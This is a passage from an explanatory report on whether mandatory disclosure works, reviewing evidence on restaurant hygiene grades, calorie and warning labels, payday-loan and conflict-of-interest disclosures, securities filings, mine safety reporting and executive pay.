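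*Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) compared salmonella infections in New York City with those in the rest of the state from 1994 to 2015. Between 2010 and 2015, the city's rate fell from 15.9 to 10.7 cases per 100,000 people, while the rate elsewhere in the state fell from 12.9 to 11.7. After allowing for earlier trends, the paper estimated that infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state.

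Relative to the period before letter grades, infections fell by 8.8% a year in the city and by 7.5% a year in the surrounding counties. This pattern appears similar to the one in Los Angeles and Orange County, and it makes it harder to credit the grades for the city's decline. Firestone and Hedberg suggest that commuters may have benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city, since about 550,000 people travel to work in Manhattan from outside the city. A regional change in the food supply could also produce the same pattern. Besides introducing grades, the city changed how often it inspected restaurants, increased the risk of fines and offered more training. Firestone and Hedberg call the result an association and say it does not establish cause.

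The New York evidence on behaviour is firmer. Firestone and Hedberg cite earlier research that found that 35% more restaurants earned As in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. After 18 months, 81% of adults in the city had seen the cards, and 88% of those adults considered them when deciding where to eat.

Customers' choices then affected restaurants' finances. Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues, in *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, followed more than 15,000 New York restaurants for 28 months and controlled for how well each complied with food safety rules. Restaurants with an A earned more and were less likely to close than those with a B, and those with a C did worse than either. But Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues compared the city with bordering counties and found no average effect on graded restaurants' revenues. Both results can be true if grades mainly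 move diners from one restaurant to another. Meltzer and colleagues also found that compliance improved and fines fell after a period of adjustment.

Surveys of American health agencies report much larger differences in illness, but they are hard to interpret. *Displaying Restaurant Inspection Grades Linked to Fewer Foodborne Illness Outbreaks* (Henderson, 2022) describes a survey sent to 790 inspection programmes, of which 149 replied. Agencies that posted results at the restaurant reported 55% fewer outbreaks on average than agencies that published them only online. Agencies that used some kind of grade reported 61% fewer than those that did not. A follow-up using national outbreak records found differences in the same direction.

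These figures compare different agencies, not the same agency before and after it began grading. An agency that grades restaurants may also have more inspectors or different kinds of restaurants. Agencies also differ in how many outbreaks they detect, and one that investigates few complaints will look safe. In a paper on complaint systems and restaurant inspections, Kim, Edmundson and Hedberg (2024) tried to correct for detection by asking how agencies handled complaints. Among the 70 agencies they analysed, those with letter grades had 93% fewer outbreaks, while those with numerical scores had almost three times as many. Posting results at the restaurant had no clear association with outbreaks.

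Kim and colleagues suggest that diners find letters easier to understand than numbers. That might explain a modest difference, but posting a grade is unlikely to prevent 93% of outbreaks, since many start with ingredients contaminated before they reach the kitchen. The published margin of error for the 93% figure doesn't include the figure itself, probably because of a misprint. The survey covered too few agencies to show what effect grades have, though it can help researchers decide what to study next.

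### Inspectors and the last point

A grade is only as reliable as the inspection behind it, and posting grades affects inspectors too. Before 1998, scores in Los Angeles formed a smooth curve. Afterwards, there was a spike at 90, the lowest score that earns an A, and a dip at 89. Some restaurants may have aimed for exactly 90, since a higher score brings no extra customers. But Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have narrowly missed an A. Inspectors told them they felt far more pressure from restaurants than before.

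The pattern continued long after the cards were introduced. For eleven kinds of violation, Los Angeles inspectors can deduct either two points or four. In inspections from 2014 to 2016, they were more likely to deduct two when doing so would give the restaurant a better grade.

In New York, restaurants can also contest violations before an administrative tribunal. Rothbart, Bae and colleagues used 222,527 inspection records from 2007 to 2014 to compare restaurants on either side of a cut-off, which should otherwise be similar. The tribunal was more likely to reduce violations and improve grades when a grade was at stake. Some of those changes may have corrected inspectors' mistakes, but restaurants whose inspections had similar mistakes and no grade at stake got less relief.

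Inspectors also disagree with one another. *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho's 2012 study of New York, concluded that inspectors differed enough to make the city's grades unreliable, and that grading had distorted how the city used its enforcement resources. Similar doubts led the US Food and Drug Administration to drop grading from its model food code in 1976, after recommending it for decades.

Jin and Leslie argue that a grade is an imperfect but informative signal. Before grading, the scores of two randomly chosen Los Angeles restaurants differed by 13.5 points on average, while two inspections of the same restaurant differed by 8.8. Scores therefore partly reflected lasting differences between restaurants, although the 8.8-point difference between inspections is nearly the full width of a grade.

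Even a perfectly consistent score would help prevent illness only if it measured the things that make people ill. A restaurant can improve its score by repairing its ceiling, for example, while a cook infected with salmonella continues to prepare food. Studies have found mixed evidence that low scores predict outbreaks. *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025* (2026) repeats the warning that scores do not always match where outbreaks occur.

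### Compulsory and voluntary display

At first, not every restaurant in Los Angeles County had to display its grade card. Each of the county's 88 self-governing cities could decide whether to require it. In cities that had not yet done so, inspectors still issued cards, but owners could choose whether to display them. Hygiene scores rose by 3.25 points where display was voluntary, about three-quarters of the 4.4-point rise where it was compulsory.

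The small difference between voluntary and compulsory display seems to support the theory of unravelling. But before 1998, restaurants apparently did not post their scores, although they were free to. Jin and Leslie suggest that they lacked a standard card that customers would recognise. They also warn against reading much into the small difference. Most cities made display compulsory within a year, and owners who expected this had reason to clean up early. Diners in the voluntary cities may also have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for an inspection. In those cities, an A raised revenue by only 3.3%, and the effects of a B or C could not be distinguished from that of an A. Governments nonetheless used the study almost entirely to argue for compulsory display.

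The United Kingdom offers a longer-lasting contrast, because Wales made restaurants display their hygiene ratings, which run from 0 to 5, in 2013 and Northern Ireland did the same in 2016, while England left the choice to businesses. Anyone can look up an English restaurant's rating online, but a passer-by may think nothing of a missing sticker. Counting stickers can show whether compulsory display makes ratings more visible. To find out whether it prevents illness, researchers would need to compare infection trends before and after each change and check for outbreaks that affected one country more than another. *Scores on doors* (2019), a policy essay, argues that compulsory display can be effective if authorities do it properly, but it offers no new data on illness.

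### Whether kitchens became cleaner

Without the hospital result, Jin and Leslie's best remaining evidence of cleaner kitchens is that violations such as poor ventilation, broken washbasins and damaged walls fell by about 19% after the cards came in. An inspector can't easily ignore these problems, because the next inspector would notice them. The drop therefore suggests that owners spent money on their premises and did not merely argue for better scores.

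Stricter enforcement of existing prohibitions, rather than the grade cards, may explain part of disclosure's best-known success. The television report also led Los Angeles to enforce its existing rules much more strictly. Ho and colleagues describe how the county began closing restaurants at three times the usual rate, hired dozens of inspectors and adopted a tougher policy on repeated critical violations. The ordinance that created the cards also required managers to obtain food safety certificates. An owner who fixed the ventilation in early 1998 may have feared losing an A or being shut down, and a before-and-after comparison of scores can't separate the two effects.

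This problem affects the revenue findings less, because the crackdown applied across the county while restaurants received different grades at different times. There is good causal evidence that grades affect where people eat, and strong evidence that they affect how inspectors and tribunals treat borderline cases. Grades probably also led some restaurants to improve their hygiene, though it is uncertain by how much.

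Researchers may not know for some time whether hygiene grades prevent illness. Los Angeles County, with more than nine million people, averaged only 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, and many of those patients fell ill from food they ate at home. If grades prevented one admission in twenty, a single outbreak from contaminated eggs could hide the benefit. Laboratory-confirmed cases were about eight times as common, so they make an effect easier to detect, but only if the comparison area has the same outbreaks.

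## Consumer labels, warnings and conflict-of-interest statements

A hygiene grade rates a restaurant for diners, but they have to interpret a menu's calorie count themselves. The count helps only people who know roughly how many calories they need and care about eating more than that. Labels on food and loans are therefore a harder test of what individual buyers do with information, and researchers have run randomised experiments on several of them. Most buyers ignore most labels. Those who respond tend to change their purchases slightly, or more if the label corrects a mistaken belief. Some labels also work because producers change the product, and some disclosures leave people worse off than no disclosure would.

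### Calorie counts on menus

In 2008 New York City began requiring restaurant chains to post calories on their menus as prominently as prices. *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants* (Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen, 2010) studied the effect using records of more than 100 million Starbucks purchases, comparing 222 stores in New York with 94 in Boston and Philadelphia, where no such law applied. Average calories per purchase in New York fell by 6%, from 247 to 232, and stayed lower for the ten months of data after posting began.

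Almost all of the reduction came from food rather than drinks, mainly because people bought fewer food items. Cardholders who had averaged more than 250 calories per purchase cut their calories per purchase by 26%. Starbucks did not lose revenue overall, and revenue rose 3% at its stores within 100 metres of a Dunkin' Donuts. But the data covered only one chain, and Bollinger and colleagues could not tell whether customers made up the calories at home.

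Later trials point to a smaller effect. The most recent pooled estimate comes from a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Clarke, Pechey and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol*, combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants and found that labels reduced the calories people selected by 0.06 standard deviations. For an average meal of 600 calories with a standard deviation of 185, that is

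0.06 × 185 ≈ 11 calories, or 1.8%.

Clarke and colleagues rate this estimate as highly certain. They estimate a larger reduction in calories eaten, 35 per meal (5.9%), but with low certainty because most of those studies were short and took place in laboratories.

In April 2022, England introduced the policy nationally, requiring restaurants, cafés and pubs with at least 250 employees to put calories on their menus. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling and energy*, questioned 6,578 customers leaving such businesses before and after the change. The share who noticed calorie information rose from 16.5% to 31.8%, but the share of all customers who said they had used it rose only from about 2% to 6%. Customers bought no fewer calories than before.

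That survey had no comparison group. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* had one, and found that noticing of calorie labels rose 4.8 percentage points more in England than in places without such a law. Part of the rise in England would probably have happened without the law.

In *Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England's calorie labelling*, Kalbus, Adams and colleagues (2026) used the purchase records of about 7,500 people and also found no evidence of a change. However, their margin of error ran from a fall of 471 calories a week to a rise of 280, and the average person in England had been buying about 2,349. The Cochrane estimate of a 1.8% fall would be 42 calories, far too few for this method to detect. The English results are therefore compatible with that estimate. Only Polden and colleagues' survey, which had a narrower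 margin of error, makes a much larger benefit look unlikely.

Even a real reduction in calories may do little for health. Kalbus and colleagues cite a model of the English law that predicted obesity would fall by 0.31% over twenty years. The model assumed people would cut 47 calories per meal, a figure from an earlier review that is about four times the current estimate.

Restaurants might have responded even if diners did not. *Changes in energy content of menu items at out-of-home food outlets* (Essman, Burgoine and colleagues, 2025) compared the menus of 78 English chains in September 2021 and September 2022. The average item fell from 445 calories to 436. Dishes that stayed on the menu had no change in calories. The average fell because chains dropped dishes averaging 458 calories and added ones averaging 434. Menus change every year and the study had no comparison group, so it is hard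 to know whether the law caused even this small drop.

### Information or a reminder

People might learn something new from calorie counts, or they might just be reminded to think about calories. The Starbucks study found signs of both. Customers in Seattle said calories mattered more to them after that city began requiring the counts, which suggests a reminder. But commuters who bought coffee both inside and outside New York also changed what they ordered in stores that had no calorie counts to remind them, so they had apparently learned something.

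Chicago Booth's *Consumer Protection Takes More Than Transparency* describes experiments by Oleg Urminsky and Indranil Goswami that separated the effect of disclosing information from the effect of prompting people to think about it. In one, people chose a chicken sandwich. Their choices averaged 529 calories when the menu did not show the count beside the ingredients, and 484 when it showed the count in large, bold type. The researchers asked a third group, which saw no prominent count, to estimate the calories, and its choices averaged 498. Thinking about calories alone therefore accounted for 31 of the 45 calories saved, or about two-thirds.

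If most of the effect comes from the reminder, legislators should focus more on the size of the type than the precision of the number. They should also expect the effect to weaken if people stop noticing the label, although at Starbucks it had not weakened after ten months.

### Black warning labels in Chile

In June 2016 Chile began requiring packaged food to carry a black octagon on the front for each limit it exceeded on sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The octagons have phrases such as "high in sugar", which shoppers can understand without doing arithmetic. The first limits for solid food were 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams, and the government tightened them in 2018 and 2019.

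Barahona, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Food Labeling Policies*, followed about 524,000 regular customers of Walmart, Chile's largest food retailer. After the labels appeared, the sugar in their purchases fell by 9%, from 27.3 to 24.9 grams per dollar spent, and calories fell by 6%. The researchers then repeated the calculation as if every product had kept its 2016 recipe. Sugar and calories still fell, but by less, so both shoppers' choices and producers' recipe changes had contributed.

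Shoppers usually switched to another product of the same kind rather than to a different kind of food, and they switched more often where the label surprised them. Barahona and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which had no such labels at the time. People's beliefs about the sugar in soft drinks correlated closely with the actual amounts (0.94), but their beliefs about the calories in breakfast cereal correlated only weakly (0.23). In Chile, sales of labelled cereals fell by about 26% relative to unlabelled ones, compared with about 10% for soft drinks.

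*Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and Otero, 2023), an earlier study of cereal alone, found the same pattern between brands. Demand for labelled cereals that people had wrongly thought were healthy fell by 40% relative to unlabelled cereals and stayed down. Demand for cereals already known to be sugary or high in calories fell only slightly and temporarily.

Producers reformulated their products where it was easy to do so. According to *Changes in the amount of nutrient of packaged foods and beverages*, the share of products over at least one limit fell from 51% to 44% after the first phase. Yogurt makers reformulated virtually all their products that had exceeded the sugar limit, because sweeteners can replace sugar in yogurt without much loss of taste. Cookie makers reformulated only 5% of the products that would have needed a label, because sugar also gives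 cookies their bulk. Many reformulated products ended up just under the limit, much as Los Angeles restaurants clustered at 90 points.

Barahona and colleagues modeled the cereal market and estimated that, if firms had changed nothing, shoppers' choices alone would have cut the sugar people got from cereal by 6.8% and the calories by 0.6%. Reformulation lowered the concentration of sugar in cereals by 11.5% and of calories by 2.8%. These two sets of percentages can't be added, because the first describes what people bought and the second what the cereals contained. In the model, the benefit to consumers was 70% larger when firms could respond than when they could not.

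The most direct split between the effects of recipe changes and purchasing changes is for drinks. Sehgal, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Immediate Beverage Reformulation and Sustained Consumer Behavior Change*, analysed household purchases from 2015 to mid-2019. Sugar from drinks fell by 35%, from 17.1 to 11.2 grams per person per day. Their method changes one factor at a time, so the separate effects may not add up to the total. Suppose a household buys ten bottles with 10 grams of sugar each, then the maker cuts the sugar to 8 grams per bottle and the household cuts back to nine bottles. Its sugar falls by 28 grams, from 100 to 72. The new recipe alone would have saved 20 grams and the smaller purchase alone 10, a total of 30. The 2-gram difference arises because the bottle the household stopped buying would have contained 8 grams under the new recipe, not 10. Researchers have to report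 such combined effects separately.

| Source of the fall in sugar from drinks | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Shoppers bought smaller amounts | 36% |
| Shoppers switched between drinks | 11% |
| Producers reformulated drinks | 19% |
| Producers introduced and withdrew drinks | 7% |
| Combined effects and remainder | 27% |

Shoppers therefore account for nearly half of the fall and producers for about a quarter. In the first two years, reformulation cut 1.1 grams a day and smaller purchases cut 1.2. After the limits tightened in 2018, shoppers' switching cut 1.1 grams and smaller purchases 0.8, but reformulation cut only another 0.3, perhaps because firms had made the cheap changes first.

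The law covered the whole country, so neither the Walmart study nor the drinks study had an unaffected comparison group, and Chileans might have bought less sugar anyway. The law also banned selling labelled products in schools and advertising them to children, so some of the apparent effect of the labels may be due to those prohibitions.

### The cost of a payday loan in dollars

Disclosure can also fail because the information is in the wrong form. A payday loan is a small, expensive loan that the borrower is supposed to repay on the next payday. American law requires lenders to state the annual interest rate, often around 400%, but many people borrow anyway and then repeatedly pay the fee to extend the loan.

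In *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases, and Payday Borrowing* (2011), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse tested other ways of presenting the cost. Working with a national chain of payday lenders, they randomly varied what was printed on customers' cash envelopes. One envelope showed the total fees in dollars on a $300 loan, which were $45 for two weeks and $270 if the loan was extended for three months. The same debt on a credit card would have cost $2.50 and $15.

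Customers who received the envelope with dollar figures were about 11% less likely to take out payday loans over the next four months than those who received a plain one. An envelope comparing annual interest rates had a weaker and less certain effect. Borrowers could have worked out most of the dollar figures themselves, but seeing them countered the habit of thinking about one fee at a time.

An 11% reduction is a good result for a printed envelope, but most of the borrowing continued. Bertrand and Morse also had only this chain's records, so some customers may have borrowed elsewhere. This result might satisfy a legislator who thinks payday loans are merely misunderstood, but one who thinks they should not exist would need a prohibition, such as the low interest-rate caps that some American states use to keep payday lenders out.

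### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Doctors, brokers and other advisers often have to disclose when they stand to gain from their advice, in the hope that clients will treat it with suitable caution. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore showed how such disclosure can go wrong.

In one experiment, students guessed the value of coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, so they relied on advice from other students who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. In half of the cases where advisers earned more for high guesses, the guesser learned about this arrangement.

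Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers discounted the advice more when the conflict was disclosed, guessing about $6 below it instead of $3. But the advice was $4 higher, so their guesses still rose from about $17 to about $18. Disclosure reduced the guessers' earnings and increased the advisers'.

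Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel that, having warned the listener, they are free to pursue their own interests, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Listeners have no good way to work out how much to discount the advice. A client who knows that an adviser earns a commission still cannot tell whether the advice is off by 5% or 50%.

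Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure people to follow the advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after hearing about a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when people could decide in private or heard about the conflict from someone other than the adviser.

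These experiments used strangers and small sums, and the coin-jar advisers could not refuse the conflict or lose a client, as real advisers sometimes can. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose one were more likely to avoid it. A doctor who expects patients to hear about a drug company's payments might likewise refuse them. Disclosure is most likely to backfire when the adviser can't avoid the conflict and has no reputation to protect.

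### Has mandated disclosure failed?

Much of this evidence fits Ben-Shahar and Schneider's general case against disclosure. They argue that disclosure can fail because legislators require the wrong information, firms explain it badly, or readers drop out along the way. Legislators still pass such rules because they cost the government little and offend few people, and a disclosure that fails tends to lead to a longer one. A disclosure rule can also take the place of something that would work better.

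Ben-Shahar and Schneider also object that disclosure mainly helps people who are already well informed. Evidence on calorie labels partly supports this. At Starbucks, the labels reduced calories per purchase more in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods, and in England people with less education were less likely to notice or use the labels.

*Disclosure as Distribution*, a legal essay written in reply, argues that whether disclosure has failed depends on its purpose. A rule meant to respect people's right to decide for themselves can succeed without changing any decisions. If the aim is to do more good than harm, critics have to count all the benefits, including changes in what sellers do. The essay also notes that Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede that where some readers are experts, as in securities markets, disclosure can protect the inexperienced too.

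Disclosure can benefit people who ignore it. In Chile, people who buy reformulated yogurt eat less sugar even if they never look at the label. Italian drivers benefited in a similar way after parliament began requiring motorway signs in 2007 that listed petrol prices at nearby filling stations. Chicago Booth reports a study by Pradeep Chintagunta and Federico Rossi, who estimated that fewer than 10% of drivers used the signs to find the cheapest petrol. Prices at stations near the motorway still fell for all drivers by one euro cent per litre, about 20% of the stations' margin.

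But sellers do not always respond to disclosure in a way that helps buyers. Twenty-seven American states made hospitals publish their average charges for common procedures. Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd and Mark Maffett found that the published charges fell by 6.4%, mostly because hospitals lowered them and not because patients went elsewhere. These were list prices, from which insurers negotiate discounts. Hospitals protected their reputations by lowering the list prices, the only ones the public could see, but they also gave smaller discounts, so the amounts actually paid did not fall.

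Legislators could often have anticipated such results by asking how the information was supposed to change anything. Dalley (2007), in *The Use and Misuse of Disclosure as a Regulatory System*, complains that many disclosure rules never specify this. She traces the idea of disclosure to an English rule of 1360 that replaced a fixed price for fish with a ban on selling it in secret, but she argues that most modern versions copy American securities law without the conditions that help it work. Investors can hire analysts to read company reports, and new information quickly affects a share price that the company's managers care about, but people choosing food or a surgeon have nothing comparable.

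## Securities filings and the behaviour of companies

Investors are the most capable readers of any kind of mandatory disclosure. They lose money if they misread a report, and they can sell their shares within minutes. Disclosure is therefore most likely to work in company filings, but after sixty years of research economists still disagree about whether the original American laws helped investors. Some of the best evidence that filings change how companies behave comes from mining companies, which have had to include their safety records in their financial reports since 2010.

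### What companies file and who reads it

Listed American companies file an annual report on Form 10-K and three quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, according to Morgan Lewis' *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting Framework for Exchange Act Issuers* (2026). They must also report certain important events promptly on Form 8-K. An outside auditor checks the annual accounts, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can punish companies that file false ones. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a board to oversee the auditors and required auditors to assess companies' internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud.

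The main readers of securities filings are fund managers, analysts and credit rating agencies. They have more power over a company than the same number of customers would, because a few trades set the price of every share. A restaurant with a poor hygiene grade, by comparison, loses only the business of diners who stay away. Suppose a company has 100 million shares worth $10 each and a filing reveals a problem. Investors sell one million shares, and the price falls to $9.80. The company is now worth $20 million less, although 99% of its shares were not traded.

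Professional readers often know the news in a filing before it is published. Leuz and Wysocki note that annual reports move share prices only modestly, if at all, and much less than earnings announcements do. Until 2000 companies could also brief favoured analysts in private. Regulation Fair Disclosure then prohibited them from giving important information to selected investors or analysts without telling the public at the same time. Studies suggest that the rule narrowed the information gap between well-connected investors and everyone else, but that analysts stopped covering some smaller companies. Analysts have less reason to study a company if they can't learn anything before their competitors do. But the rule took effect during the stock market crash of 2000, so researchers have struggled to isolate its effects.

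### The laws of 1933 and 1934

The first economists to measure the effects of American securities law were mostly unimpressed. In 1964 George Stigler compared the returns on newly issued shares before and after the law required companies to register them with the SEC. If the law had protected investors from bad offerings, new shares should have performed better afterwards. He found little difference in their returns relative to the market.

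Returns on new shares did become less variable. Supporters of the law took this as a sign that investors could now judge risk more accurately. Opponents pointed out that risky borrowers had increasingly sold their bonds to a few large investors in private sales that did not require registration. If the riskiest companies left the public market, the remaining ones would look safer even if investors were no better at judging risk.

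Many companies on the New York Stock Exchange had voluntarily published their sales and profits before 1934. In 1973 George Benston used them as a comparison group for the companies that had not. The law should have affected the second group more, but he found little evidence that its shares became less risky relative to the first group's. In earlier work he had also found little evidence of fraud in financial statements issued before the law.

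Neither design can settle the question. The laws covered every company traded on an exchange, so Stigler had no unaffected group to compare against, and his comparison spans the Great Depression. Some companies in Benston's study had chosen to disclose before the law required it, which suggests that they differed from the others in ways that could also affect their risk. The law affected them too, because they could no longer stop disclosing and faced penalties for lying.

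A later study by Robert Daines and Charles Jones found that after the laws passed, shares traded on exchanges became easier to buy and sell than shares the laws did not cover. But the improvement was often larger for companies that had already been disclosing than for those that had to start. The figures fit two explanations. Investors may have trusted voluntary disclosures more once the law backed them. In that case, Benston's comparison group had also benefited from the law, and subtracting its improvement would have hidden much of the effect. Alternatively, something other than the law may have made shares easier to trade.

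### Share prices after 1964

Congress provided a better test in 1964, when it extended the disclosure rules to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange. Companies already on an exchange had been filing for thirty years and could serve as a comparison group. Also, no depression or scandal on the scale of the 1930s confused the results.

Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) compared the over-the-counter companies most affected by the law with exchange-listed companies of similar size and valuation. Between the bill's proposal and the date it took effect, the affected companies' shares gained 11.5% to 22.1% more. In a separate test, a company's shares rose about 3.5% more than expected around the time investors learned that it had begun to comply. The unusual gains stopped once the law was in force, which is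 reassuring because a flaw in the method would probably have kept producing them.

Robert Battalio and colleagues challenged this result in 2011 by studying over-the-counter companies that announced a move to the New York Stock Exchange. Before 1964, such a move also committed the company to full disclosure. After 1964, the company was disclosing anyway, so investors should have welcomed the announcement less. They found no significant difference in how share prices reacted. They suggest that the 1964 law changed little because the dealers' association already made most of these companies send audited accounts to shareholders each year. Leuz and Wysocki reply that the SEC's rules may still have been stricter, or more strictly enforced, and they call for evidence that doesn't rely on share prices.

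Even if the gains are real, they may not measure a benefit to society. If a company is worth $100 million but outsiders expect its controlling owners to divert $10 million to themselves, they will value its shares at $90 million. If disclosure stops the diversion, the shares rise by 11%, but the company produces no more than before and the insiders lose what the other shareholders gain. Greenstone and colleagues did find that affected companies' operating performance improved relative to that of unaffected companies, which would be more than a transfer between shareholders. They interpret the improvement as a sign that managers focused more on shareholders' interests. Better disclosure could also have made it cheaper for these companies to raise money.

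### Companies that left the market

The next extension, in 1999, required every company quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic market for the shares of much smaller companies, to file with the SEC or leave. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005) found that more than 2,600 companies, which Leuz and Wysocki put at 76% of that part of the market, ended up in the Pink Sheets, a less regulated market where shares were harder to sell. The rule produced no new filings from these companies, and their shareholders lost money.

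Companies that stayed and began filing also fell in value around the time of the rule change, although their shares became easier to trade. Companies that had been filing all along rose in value and their shares also became easier to trade, perhaps because the market as a whole gained a better reputation. This is some of the only evidence that a securities disclosure rule benefits companies other than the one disclosing. It depends on the comparison with small NASDAQ companies, which may have been following a different trend.

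Small companies leave because much of the cost of filing is fixed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required auditors to assess internal controls only at companies with more than $75 million of publicly held shares. Peter Iliev compared companies just above and just below that line, which faced similarly anxious investors after Enron, and estimated that the requirement raised audit fees by 86%, or about $530,000 a year for the average company in his sample. For a company with $80 million of publicly held shares, that would be about 0.7% of the shares' value every year. Some companies took steps to stay below the line. The cost later fell when regulators relaxed the auditing standard.

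Companies that stay under the disclosure rules can change how they mislead investors. Several studies found that after 2002 managers relied less on accounting adjustments to reach profit targets and more on business decisions such as cutting or delaying spending. A company that postpones research to make this quarter's profit look better is running its business worse, even though its accounts may be accurate.

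### Why more studies have not settled the matter

Evidence on real effects and the wider market was scarce, and Leuz and Wysocki found that few studies could attribute even the changes at individual companies to a rule. In their view, researchers were still far from being able to quantify the costs and benefits of disclosure rules.

Leuz and Wysocki also doubt that consistent results across many studies are reassuring, because the studies tend to share the same weaknesses. If ten studies compare companies before and after the same scandal, researchers can mistake the scandal's effects for the law's in all ten. A rule's benefits are also harder to measure when they spread to other companies. If a rule makes trading 10% easier for new filers and 4% easier for existing ones, a researcher who uses existing filers as the comparison group will estimate an effect of 6% and miss the benefit to existing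 filers. Measuring that benefit requires a third group that the rule did not affect, even indirectly.

The evidence on real effects can be fragile, as research on corporate investment shows. Two studies found that American companies invested less than foreign ones after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which seemed to confirm complaints that the law discouraged risk-taking. Rui Albuquerque and Julie Zhu then showed that the decline had begun in 1999, three years before Congress passed the law. They also compared companies on either side of the $75 million line and found that those subject to the stricter rules spent more on research and development, although this may not hold for much larger companies.

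### Mine safety records in financial reports

Twenty-nine miners died in April 2010 when West Virginia's Upper Big Branch coal mine exploded. Inspectors had issued more than 600 citations for safety violations there in the previous 18 months, according to Columbia University's State of the Planet. Congress responded by adding a section to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform it was then drafting. Under the U.S. Code, every SEC-registered company that operates a mine must list each mine's safety violations in every periodic report. It must also file a Form 8-K whenever an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which signals an especially serious hazard.

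The federal mine safety agency already published all of this information on its website, so the rule was an unusual test of whether it matters where information appears. Records from before the law were available for both listed and private mine owners.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners file with the SEC with mines whose owners do not. The study covered 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. After the rule took effect, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the SEC filers' mines, relative to the other mines. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports the same figures and a 0.9% fall in productivity. Another version of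 the paper by Christensen and colleagues puts both the citation and injury declines at about 11%, so the injury estimate is slightly less settled.

The fall in citations is especially useful evidence because government inspectors issue them, whereas mine operators report their own injuries and might report fewer if they know investors are watching. The loss of productivity also suggests that mines changed how they operated, since better paperwork alone would not normally slow production.

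Investors seem to have noticed the filings, which the researchers call "the billboards of the financial community". Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent danger order on Form 8-K as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. Funds dedicated to socially responsible investment reacted most strongly. The median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points more negative with an 8-K, or $14 million for a company worth $1 billion. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, another version of the research, estimated the average fall after such a filing at 0.39%, or $3.9 million for the same company. The two figures measure different things, but avoiding either loss could justify paying for a safety improvement.

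A separate study of coal companies casts some doubt on this explanation. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to the safety figures in periodic reports and only mixed evidence of a reaction to fatal accidents. Investors may care about a prompt warning of one serious danger but ignore a quarterly table of violations. If so, the tables might have influenced managers in another way, such as by making senior executives review each mine's record before filing.

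The researchers could not entirely remove another weakness in the comparison. Upper Big Branch put the whole industry under suspicion, but politicians and journalists may have watched large listed companies more closely than private ones, so some of the improvement could be a response to the disaster rather than to disclosure. Sales of mines could also distort the comparison. If a listed company sold its most dangerous mine to a private owner, the figures for listed companies would improve without making any miner safer.

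Still, this is much stronger evidence of a real effect than most research on securities law offers. It also shows disclosure working alongside a prohibition, since the citations exist only because federal law sets safety standards and inspectors enforce them. Investors who sold after an imminent danger order may have worried about miners, about fines and lost production, or about both. They would have had much less to react to if companies had instead published their own descriptions of their safety culture.

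The same act also used filings to discourage companies from buying minerals that finance armed conflict. For these filings, companies had to investigate their own suppliers rather than repeat a government inspector's findings.

### Executive pay and the ratchet

American companies must also publish what they pay their top executives. The usual argument is that managers can enrich themselves at shareholders' expense and outsiders can't easily find out. In *The Perils of Excessive Mandatory Disclosure*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Hing Nin Kwok says that much mandatory disclosure is excessive, but he makes an exception for pay and for managers' dealings with their own company because, he argues, markets have no other source for this information. He offers no data on whether publishing executives' pay lowers it.

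Disclosing executive pay might raise it, because executives and their boards also read the disclosures. Suppose five similar companies pay their chief executives $4, $5, $6, $7 and $8 million. Once the figures are public, no board wants to admit that its chief executive is mediocre, so each decides to pay at least 10% more than last year's median, and none cuts its chief executive's pay.

| | Before publication | After one year | After two years |
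|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest pay | $4.00m | $6.60m | $7.26m |
| Median pay | $6.00m | $6.60m | $7.26m |
| Average pay | $6.00m | $6.96m | $7.41m |
| Highest pay | $8.00m | $8.00m | $8.00m |

Economists call this a ratchet, because each increase raises the standard for the next one. The ratchet depends on boards aiming above the median. If they only raised lower pay to the existing median of $6 million, the average would rise once, to $6.6 million, and then stop. Shareholders could also push pay down by objecting to the highest salaries. Publishing pollution figures can embarrass a factory that releases more than its rivals, but publishing pay gives an executive who earns less than rivals a reason to ask for more.

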